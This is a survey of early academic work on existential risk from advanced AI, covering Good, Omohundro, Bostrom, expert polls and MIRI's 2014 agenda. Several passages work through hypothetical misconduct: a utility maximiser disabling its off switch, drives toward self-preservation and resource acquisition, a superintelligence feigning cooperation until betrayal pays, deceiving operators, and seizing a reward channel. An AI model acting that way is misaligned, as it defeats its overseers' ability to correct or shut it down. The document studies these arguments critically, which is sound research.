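# Early academic research on existential risk from advanced AI: agendas, decision theory and expert assessment

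## The question and the people asking it before 2014

Research on existential risk from advanced AI is the academic study of how future AI systems might destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, and of how people could prevent that. The worry is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Academic research came much later, in the mid-2010s, when a few institutes and grant programmes began to publish lists of open problems, work out the mathematics of idealised decision-makers and ask experts for dates and probabilities. Most of that work relies on a few definitions and on one argument, whose parts were all in print by 2012.

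### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second case includes a world where people survive but lose for good the ability to shape their own future. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of the Oxford institute by one of its researchers, traces the systematic study of such risks to early papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

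A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best humans in almost all domains of interest. A chess engine is not a superintelligence because it outperforms humans only at chess.

These authors use "agent" to mean any system that selects its actions by how well they serve some goal. The system doesn't need consciousness or feelings, and engineers can build it in any way. In a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro counted neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms as agents (transcript in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*).

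A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent ranks higher. The expected utility of an act is the utility of each outcome, weighted by its probability given the act, and summed:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Suppose that a chess program's utility is the number of games it wins today. If it starts playing at once it will win eight, unless its operators switch it off first, which has a probability of one quarter. The expected utility of starting at once is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 0 = 6. The program could also use up the time of one game in disabling the off switch and then win seven for certain, which gives 7. A program that maximises expected utility therefore disables the switch, although nobody gave it any aversion to being off. Lower the chance of a shutdown to one in ten and the ranking flips, because 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.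 (Philosophers disagree about "given the act": causal decision theorists count only what the act brings about, while evidential decision theorists also count what it is evidence of.)

### The starting argument

In outline, the early researchers reasoned like this:

1. Good's intelligence explosion. People build a machine that outperforms them at every intellectual task, including the design of machines. It designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, and human intelligence falls far behind.
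2. Omohundro's drives. Whatever goal such a machine has, it will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the goal unchanged and acquiring resources.
3. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine need not have goals that people would approve of.
4. The conclusion. Unless its designers prevent it, a powerful machine will probably compete with people for resources and resist their attempts to correct it.

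Irving John Good was a British mathematician who had worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park. His article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later authors date to 1965, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a widely cited passage, which Vernor Vinge reprinted in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good called the machine the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

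Good's inference to an intelligence explosion assumes that machines' ability to design better machines grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, and that slow work such as building hardware or running experiments does not hold the process back. He called the explosion unquestionable, but the passage does not estimate its speed. Speed matters because people would have time to notice and fix a bad goal if machines improved over decades, but might be unable to recover from the first mistake if they improved in weeks.

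In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) asked what a sufficiently advanced system would do with its abilities. Using a chess robot as his example, he defined "drives" as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His derivation starts with consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money and time without ending up better off. The expected utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann in the 1940s, generalises this by showing that an agent that cannot be exploited in this way must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. A system able to rewrite itself would gain by removing such inconsistencies, so Omohundro expected it to come close to maximising expected utility.

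The rest follows because a maximiser rates every future by the utility function it has now. A system built to collect books would give a very low score to a modification that made it burn them, so it would protect its present goal. A chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives no weight to the harm done to whoever held those resources before. Omohundro doubted that engineers could simply forbid the dangerous steps, because a system barred from altering its own code could build a second system to run the altered code.

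He allowed for exceptions, such as a utility function that refers to itself, or an agent that adopts a taste for revenge even when revenge harms it, because a visible threat deters attackers. But the argument mainly assumes that the system chooses its actions by their long-run consequences in the world, that it represents the fact that people can switch it off, and that it gains more than it loses by resisting. In the chess example, this last condition depended on a single probability. The starting point about consistency is also weaker than it looks. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that an agent that never meets anyone out to exploit it, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having incoherent beliefs and may save effort.

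The idea met considerable hostility. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected audiences to ask how to design safe systems, but some members stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a response to a natural objection to Omohundro, that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to harm people. Bostrom argues that intelligence, by which he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, can serve more or less any final goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp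 them. Bostrom admits some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may have no room for a complicated goal, or a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

This defence works, but the narrow definition of intelligence limits the thesis to a claim about what is possible. It does not establish how likely a real project is to end up with a harmful goal, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install. He adds that a machine which only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. That is plausible if a programmer writes the goal by hand, but which goals a machine learns from training on data is a separate, empirical question.

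In the same paper Bostrom restated Omohundro's claim more cautiously as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, stable goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because most people file tax returns without feeling a drive to do so. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as no other action scored higher. He accepted, however, that expanding may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot do so easily, and that rivals of similar power complicate the analysis in ways nobody yet understood.

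His closing example, which became the standard worry, was a superintelligence that calculates pi. It might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits. Once it expects more digits from destroying people, its behaviour changes at once, though its goal stays the same. Its good conduct until then would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

The argument assumes that advanced AI will consist of agents with goals. Good's definition does not require this, and Eric Drexler, who worked alongside Bostrom in Oxford, later objected mainly to this assumption. As Sandberg reports, Drexler argued in 2019 that in many situations there is little need for a goal-directed system, and that a collection of separate AI services could provide much of the benefit with less danger.

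### Who was working on it

Very few people were asking the question before 2014. The oldest of the organisations working on it was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, according to the EA Forum's entry on it. For years it did research, ran a public conference called the Singularity Summit, and taught rational thinking. It then handed the conference to Singularity University and the training to a separate centre, and in January 2013 it announced a new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and a "singular focus on research" (MIRI 2013). In November 2012 it had held a week on logic and probability that it later called its first research workshop. There were four participants, according to its blog (MIRI 2013): Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály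 Bárász of Google.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005. Its money came from James Martin, who gave the university over £70 million, though Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* notes that only a small portion went to FHI. In its first years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director, and its first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg writes that staff sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. AI became a main subject around 2011, when FHI hired Stuart Armstrong to work on AI safety and held its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke.

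The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge in 2012. CSER's announcement of the plan, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, opened with Good's paper but gave the centre a wider remit, from biotechnology to AI. CSER's first executive director came from FHI.

Established AI researchers had considered the question by then, and most were sceptical. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. Many of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated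 the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs' interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The chairs also played down the parallel with 1975, because the biologists had faced fast-moving developments while AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

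The panel's opinion deserves weight because its members knew what the systems of the day could do. But it is a weak reply to Omohundro because the interim report contains no counter-argument. The report does recommend research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some panellists wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". Horvitz later set up a long-running programme at Stanford, and his *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) listed loss of control among eighteen topics for it. He still expected the harm from delays in putting useful AI to work to outweigh the concerns some people had raised.

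### Bostrom's book and the AI of 2014

Until 2014, an academic who wanted to examine the argument had to assemble it from Good's old article, a short conference paper, a philosophy journal and many blog posts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* presented it in one book. He had begun a book about existential risk in general in 2009, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. A draft circulated at FHI's 2011 conference, so specialists had argued over the material for three years before publication. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Sandberg credits it with helping to start a worldwide debate.

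Researchers could cite a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and move on to their own problem. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's research agenda, cites chapter 4 for the intelligence explosion, chapter 8 for the incentive to deceive operators and chapter 12 for the difficulty of specifying good goals, and states the case for concern in less than a page. The book also gave critics a common text to respond to.

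No AI system of the time came close to fitting Bostrom's argument, so neither he nor his readers could test it on a machine. Bart Selman, Horvitz's co-chair, described the state of the field about five years after the panel met. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he named machine perception as the main advance: after more than fifty years, systems were starting to "see" and "hear". Earlier robots had planned and reasoned on the assumption that someone would supply the perceptual input. The improvement came from deep learning, which uses neural networks. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime, and Selman noted that the field had not predicted the advance.

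AI programs in 2014 still lacked common sense and could not grasp the deeper meaning of language. Selman's example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam. A child knows that "it" is the table, but the programs had no reliable way to work that out. (Language models can now interpret such sentences easily.) Despite these limits, Selman reported that a good fraction of AI researchers had come to see human-level AI as approaching since 2009, though there was no consensus on what anyone should do about it.

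## The first polls of AI experts, 1972 to 2013

Selman's report of a shift in his colleagues' views was only an impression. Others had already tried to measure such opinions with polls, but the polls were small, and the answers, especially on risk, depended heavily on which group they polled.

### Michie and the conference polls

The earliest known poll dates from 1972. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported that 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI had estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, says in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Respondents apparently had five options, from 5 years to more than 50, and nearly all chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50, in roughly equal numbers.

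Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the 1972 results as percentages (0, 1, 17, 19 and 25), but these add up to only 62, so they are probably head counts. If so, the median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and gets the same median. She notes that the median in almost all later surveys was only 30 to 40 years away, so the computer scientists of 1972 were, if anything, more cautious than their successors.

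That doesn't fit the familiar story of reckless early optimism, though the story has some basis. A review of past forecasts by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2016) cites a claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. But such statements come from people who chose to speak in public, while a poll also reaches people who have no exciting predictions to share.

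Michie's respondents also judged the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who answered, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". These options had no probabilities attached, so the results are not directly comparable with later figures. Still, the idea clearly had support beyond a fringe. In June 1972 Michie and nine other men from the field and related industries met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a history of that meeting, describes how they put off any action until the technology was more capable. It calls their claim that 1972 was "too early" to speculate disingenuous, partly because they feared for their funding.

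The next polls took place at conferences. In 2006, participants at a meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field used voting devices to say when machines would simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 people, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never. The organisers did not publish these results, but Müller had attended and later obtained them.

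People who were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human ability across all kinds of tasks, were more optimistic. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel polled 21 participants at an AGI conference in 2009, on paper and not anonymously. The participants gave AI a 50% chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, passing the Turing test (holding a written conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's) by 2040, and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 anonymous answers at the Winter Intelligence Conference, a response rate of 41%. The median date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050. The Dartmouth question set a stricter standard than these two polls, but the respondents also differed, since few people who believe AGI is impossible attend an AGI conference.

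### The Müller and Bostrom poll

In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller set out to poll a larger and more varied sample. They expected some researchers to object to the phrase "human-level", so they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that could do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption and to give the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI would exist. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

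Müller and Bostrom invited four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Most were theorists, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
- AGI: participants in two linked Oxford conferences in December 2012, one on building AGI and one on its impacts and risks.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
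- TOP100: the hundred most cited living authors in AI.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | HLMI, 90% | "Extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

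The years in the table are medians, and the last column gives mean probabilities. Someone who belonged to two groups answered once but counted in both, so probably a little under 170 people responded.

The groups roughly agreed on dates, with medians for a 50% chance that lie within ten years of each other. However, the overall median of 2040 matches the AGI group's median, and every other group's was 2048 or later. The mean is 2081 because a few people named very distant years. At the 90% level, 28 people ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, but counting them as later than any date would probably move the 90% median past 2075.

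In an opening question, respondents could tick several research approaches that they thought might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). The last three are the main ingredients of today's language models. Almost 18% ticked "no method will ever contribute", but only seven people answered "never" when asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely. Many of the doubters must therefore have named a year anyway or skipped the question, which makes the precise dates less reliable.

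The third question, which bears on Good's intelligence explosion, was how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions soon after HLMI exists. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The thirty-year median was 90% in the AGI group but 50% among the most cited researchers (TOP100). The abstract's statement that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI therefore fits the AGI group much better than the TOP100.

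Finally, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run impacts of HLMI on humanity. On average they gave 24% to "extremely good", 28% to "on balance good", 17% to "more or less neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Müller and Bostrom added the last two figures and reported a chance of about one in three of a bad outcome. This combines outcomes that are bad on balance with existential catastrophe, which is very different because it rules out recovery by definition.

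### Who counts as an expert

The 18% figure depends largely on who answered. Weighting each group's mean by its number of answers gives

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 170 = 17.0%

People who skipped the question may explain the small difference from the printed 18%. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, or 42%, and because its mean was also the highest, it accounts for 60% of the total. The two technical groups, EETN and TOP100, average (26 × 6 + 29 × 8) / 55, or about 7%, and the other two average about 22%. If each group is weighted by the number of people invited, so that a low response rate doesn't reduce its share, the overall average is about 12%.

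So the same answers can yield 7%, 12%, 17% or 22%. Which figure to use depends on whose opinion the average should represent, and the people on these four lists are not a sample of any wider profession. The blog Slate Star Codex later complained that the poll had oversampled "experts at weird futurist conferences", and preferred a 2016 survey that drew on major AI conferences. The organisers' role made the imbalance worse, because people who knew them were much more likely to reply. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted or organised both Oxford events, where they announced the poll in advance.

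This doesn't make 7% the correct answer. EETN and TOP100 members knew how existing systems worked, and they hadn't gathered to discuss the dangers of AGI. But people don't learn what a far more advanced machine would do to humanity by writing highly cited papers on AI. Some of the Oxford participants had at least studied the arguments, though perhaps because they were already worried. Technical knowledge also can't explain the whole gap, because Müller and Bostrom write that the vast majority of AGI participants did technical work, even though they call both PT-AI and AGI "theoretical". The PT-AI result is perhaps the most interesting, because a group known for doubting that progress would be easy still gave existential catastrophe a probability of 18%.

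Non-response is a further problem, because people who think HLMI is a confused idea have little reason to fill in a questionnaire about it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and veteran critic of AI who had been a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents from PT-AI and TOP100 to reply, and three did. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, while the one from PT-AI gave a 50% date 55 years later than that group's. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers were too few to test this, and the other 25 people still did not reply.

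A careful reader would therefore use the range, not the average. Even its lower end, 7%, is a very high probability for a catastrophe on that scale. But the poll doesn't show whether any of the groups was good at judging such probabilities, and Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

### What makes a prediction trustworthy

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of MIRI examined past predictions to find out whether experts could forecast AI with any skill. They used a collection of 257 published predictions, going back to 1950, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had assembled for MIRI. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, usually by taking the midpoint when the author had given a range.

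The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. About a third of the predictions labelled as expert fell 16 to 25 years after they were made, soon enough to seem relevant, with little risk of the forecaster being proved wrong in the near future. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that researchers expect AI just in time to save them from death, but it did not hold up. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the author's expected death.

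Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert intuition, rather than on a model or an argument. Five people, including Good and Ray Kurzweil, were therefore counted as experts on one occasion and non-experts on another. Sotala (2016), writing under the same title, accepted the correction and added that Grace could spot the error because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

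Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the author's field. AGI researchers placed 54% of theirs between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, who were more likely to name a date over 75 years away (23% against 8%). AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version with 65 entries, shows a similar split. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for AI researchers. The 18-year gap is a rough estimate because the groups had only 16 and 13 people, but it is in the same direction as Müller and Bostrom's results. AI Impacts also compared the public statements with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by about a decade, as one would expect if people with surprising views are more eager to publish them.

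The correction does not affect the other half of the 2012 paper. Drawing on psychological research into expert performance, Armstrong and Sotala argued that the nature of the task matters most. Experts do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether they were right. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and people who predict when usually get no feedback. Forecasters can improve their chances by decomposing the problem, building an explicit model and making interim predictions that others can check. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", which needs only steady work and money, from progress that needs an "insight". Project managers can often estimate grind quite well, but nobody knows how to predict when a famous unsolved conjecture will be proved. A forecast that AI will arrive once computers match the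 brain's processing power assumes that grind is enough, so it is only as reliable as the argument for that assumption.

By these standards, a poll like Müller and Bostrom's collects weak evidence, since respondents give dates based on intuition. But the standards don't reliably identify good predictions either. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) applied them to the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which predicted significant progress on language, abstraction and self-improvement in one summer. Its proposers were the best experts available, had experience of building computers and had divided the problem sensibly, but they were badly wrong. Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, attacked the field's optimism in 1965 and correctly predicted that it would fade. The three researchers also judged Omohundro's argument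 about drives better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen.

### The early dates in 2026

Michie's median respondent expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence by 2022, but none had by then. If the reprinted figures are head counts, 37 of the 62 respondents predicted it too early.

The first date in Müller and Bostrom's results was also 2022, but the median respondent gave HLMI only a 10% chance of existing by then, so its absence that year was the expected outcome. A straight line between the 10% and 50% medians puts the chance of HLMI by 2026 at about 19%, so another four years without it would be only weak evidence against the forecasts.

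Whether HLMI exists yet depends on how one reads the definition. On a literal reading it does not, because most professions involve physical work or looking after people, and no machine in October 2026 can do the jobs of nurses, cooks, builders and primary-school teachers. But Müller and Bostrom conceded that they should have specified "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. "A typical human" is equally ambiguous, as one respondent complained. A language model may well draft a contract better than a typical member of the public and still be a worse lawyer than a typical lawyer, because lawyers also have to handle long cases, clients and mistakes. Someone who counts only desk work and compares the machine with an untrained person could argue that HLMI is close or already here.

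The narrower questions are easier to check. The AGI researchers whom Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel polled in 2009 gave a machine a 50% chance of passing a third-grade exam by 2030, but language models were passing much harder exams years before that. The researchers expected the Turing test to take ten years longer, but people often mistake the same models for humans in short written conversations.

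## MIRI's technical agenda of 2014

In 2014 nobody could say whether human-level AI was ten years away or a hundred, and polls gave little reason to plan around any one date, so MIRI looked for research that would help in either case. In December 2014 it published *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a list of open problems by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, six supporting papers covered the problems in more detail. MIRI later renamed the list *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning.

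Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals. They thought the designers of such a system would need a formal understanding of why they could trust it, beyond seeing that it appeared to be aligned.

### How they chose the problems

They limited the agenda to problems that met four conditions:

- Tractable: researchers could make progress at once, without a working design for an advanced system.
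- Uncrowded: few people were studying the problem, and ordinary AI research might not solve it. Soares and Fallenstein considered program verification crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community.
- Focused: a solution would help people to align AI systems in particular, and not only to make them more capable.
- Unsafe to delegate: people could not safely leave the problem to an AI system. An automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor. But a system with reasons to deceive its operators is the wrong one to ask for designs that lack such reasons.

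The agenda meets the "focused" condition least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that some of their topics sound like general AI theory and might make it easier to build intelligent systems of any kind. They argued that developers could reach superintelligence with poorly understood methods that happen to work, but probably could not align the result without theory.

Soares and Fallenstein used an analogy with chess to argue for putting theory first. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while a chess position does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to list every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then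 work backwards to find the best move. No computer can search every possible game, but Shannon's solution defines the problem that practical chess programs approximately solve. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for general intelligence.

"Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" argued that testing could not replace a formal understanding of why a system would behave well. In one experiment from 2002, a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the seemingly relevant parts would not have produced this result, and a superintelligence would have far more ways to surprise its designers.

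The analogy supports only part of their case. Shannon's tree defines perfect play, but people trust a modern chess program because it wins, not because anyone has proved how closely it approximates the tree. Chess programmers can lose thousands of test games without harm, but the designers of a superintelligence might not survive one serious failure. That is a good reason to want something better than testing. It doesn't show that general intelligence has an ideal description as neat as a game tree, or that such a description would help anyone check a real system.

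The agenda divides its problems into three groups:

- Highly reliable agent designs: how to build a system that pursues whatever goal its designers give it. This covers world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter successors.
- Error-tolerant agent designs: how to build a system that lets people correct it, a property called corrigibility.
- Value specification: how a system could learn goals that people would approve of.

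Most of the tractable questions were in the first group. One of its four topics, decision theory, concerned how an agent should evaluate actions it would not take, especially when others could predict or copy it. The other three concerned how an agent should reason about the world, its successors and mathematics.

### An agent inside the world it models

The agenda's starting point for world models was a method that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A predictor receives a stream of 0s and 1s from its environment and has to guess the next one. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the ideal procedure, known as Solomonoff induction:

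1. Treat every computer program that prints 0s and 1s as a possible environment.
2. Give a program that is n bits long the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler programs count for more.
3. After each observation, discard every program whose output does not match it.
4. Set the probability of a 1 to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print 1 next.

Suppose only three programs are left. One is 3 bits long and prints 1 next, and the other two are 5 bits long and print 0. The probability of a 1 is then (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32), or two thirds. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates the stream, the predictions converge to the true probabilities. Marcus Hutter later extended the method to an agent called AIXI, which also chooses actions to maximise its rewards.

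No real computer can run either of them, but Soares raises a separate objection. Solomonoff's method works because the predictor is larger than its environment, since it contains every possible environment, including the true one. A robot or a data centre is a small part of the world it has to predict. Limiting the method to programs of manageable size does not solve this. A predictor that considers only programs that take at most a million steps between observations must itself take more than a million steps to simulate them all. The world that contains it therefore also takes more than a million steps, so the predictor has excluded that world and, in Soares's words, "would assign zero probability to its own existence".

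Soares calls the problem of learning about the world from inside it "naturalized induction", a term already in use at MIRI. He could not yet state it precisely. Doing so would require considering only worlds that contain the agent, but nobody had a good definition of what it means for one program to contain another. It would also require deciding how to score a predictor that can build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and how to measure the simplicity of a whole possible reality.

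He gives an example that Hutter's framework cannot represent. An agent can take one prize from a box, or all ten if it completes a very long calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Whether the agent can get all ten therefore depends on how much heat its own thinking produces. In Hutter's framework, the environment reacts only to the actions an agent chooses, not to the process of choosing them.

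A second difficulty is giving an agent goals about the world itself. AIXI maximises a reward that arrives through its input channel, so a capable version would do best by seizing control of that channel. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that pursue goals in the world instead, and they used a simple example, a machine meant to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined exactly, as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. But the machine's model of the world is a program that predicts its observations, and nothing in that program need be labelled "carbon", so someone has to work out which patterns in it correspond to carbon atoms. This may be manageable if the program represents physics atom by atom, but it is much harder if the program represents quantum physics, or if the machine replaces its model as it learns. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem "ontology identification".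 Human flourishing would be harder to specify than diamond, because nobody can define it as an arrangement of atoms.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

If people build a machine that then builds a better one, the outcome depends on how well the first machine judges the second. It has to do this without working out everything its successor would do, because a successor it could predict that fully would not be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein named this kind of reasoning "Vingean reflection" after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own. The first machine would naturally argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons in the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this argument in formal logic.

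Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can express arithmetic and make statements about their own proofs. If □P means "the system can prove P", the theorem is:

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. The statement □P → P expresses trust in the system's proofs of P, so the system can prove that those proofs are trustworthy only when it can prove P anyway. For example, if P is "0 = 1", a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

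Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied this to machines that modify themselves, and refined the work at MIRI's workshop of November 2012. They called the resulting problem the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through a version of it:

1. An agent has a safe default action. It takes a different action only if it finds a proof, in a formal theory T, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default.
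2. One possible action is to create a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. By examining the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will either take its own default action or take one that T proves to be at least as good.
4. To approve the successor, the agent must show that the second kind of action really is at least as good. For that it must prove, within T, that what T proves about such actions is true.
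5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves that every available action is at least as good as the default. In other words, the default would have to be the worst choice there is. Normally it isn't, so the agent cannot approve the successor.

The successor in this example could be an exact copy of the agent. In the model, an agent that leaves its own code unchanged also counts as creating a successor, so it cannot even justify staying as it is.

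T becomes inconsistent if it includes an axiom that whatever T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares show how such trust can go wrong even without formal logic, in what they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button at some point, and it doesn't matter when. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its next version will either press the button or have found a good argument that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

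Any remedy for the Löbian obstacle has to let an agent place some trust in its successor without letting it delay forever. Instead of proving that its successor is reliable, the agent could show that the successor is reliable if the agent itself is, and then act on the assumption that it is, as people do every day. But whatever allows the agent to act on that assumption may also allow it to leave the button to its successor.

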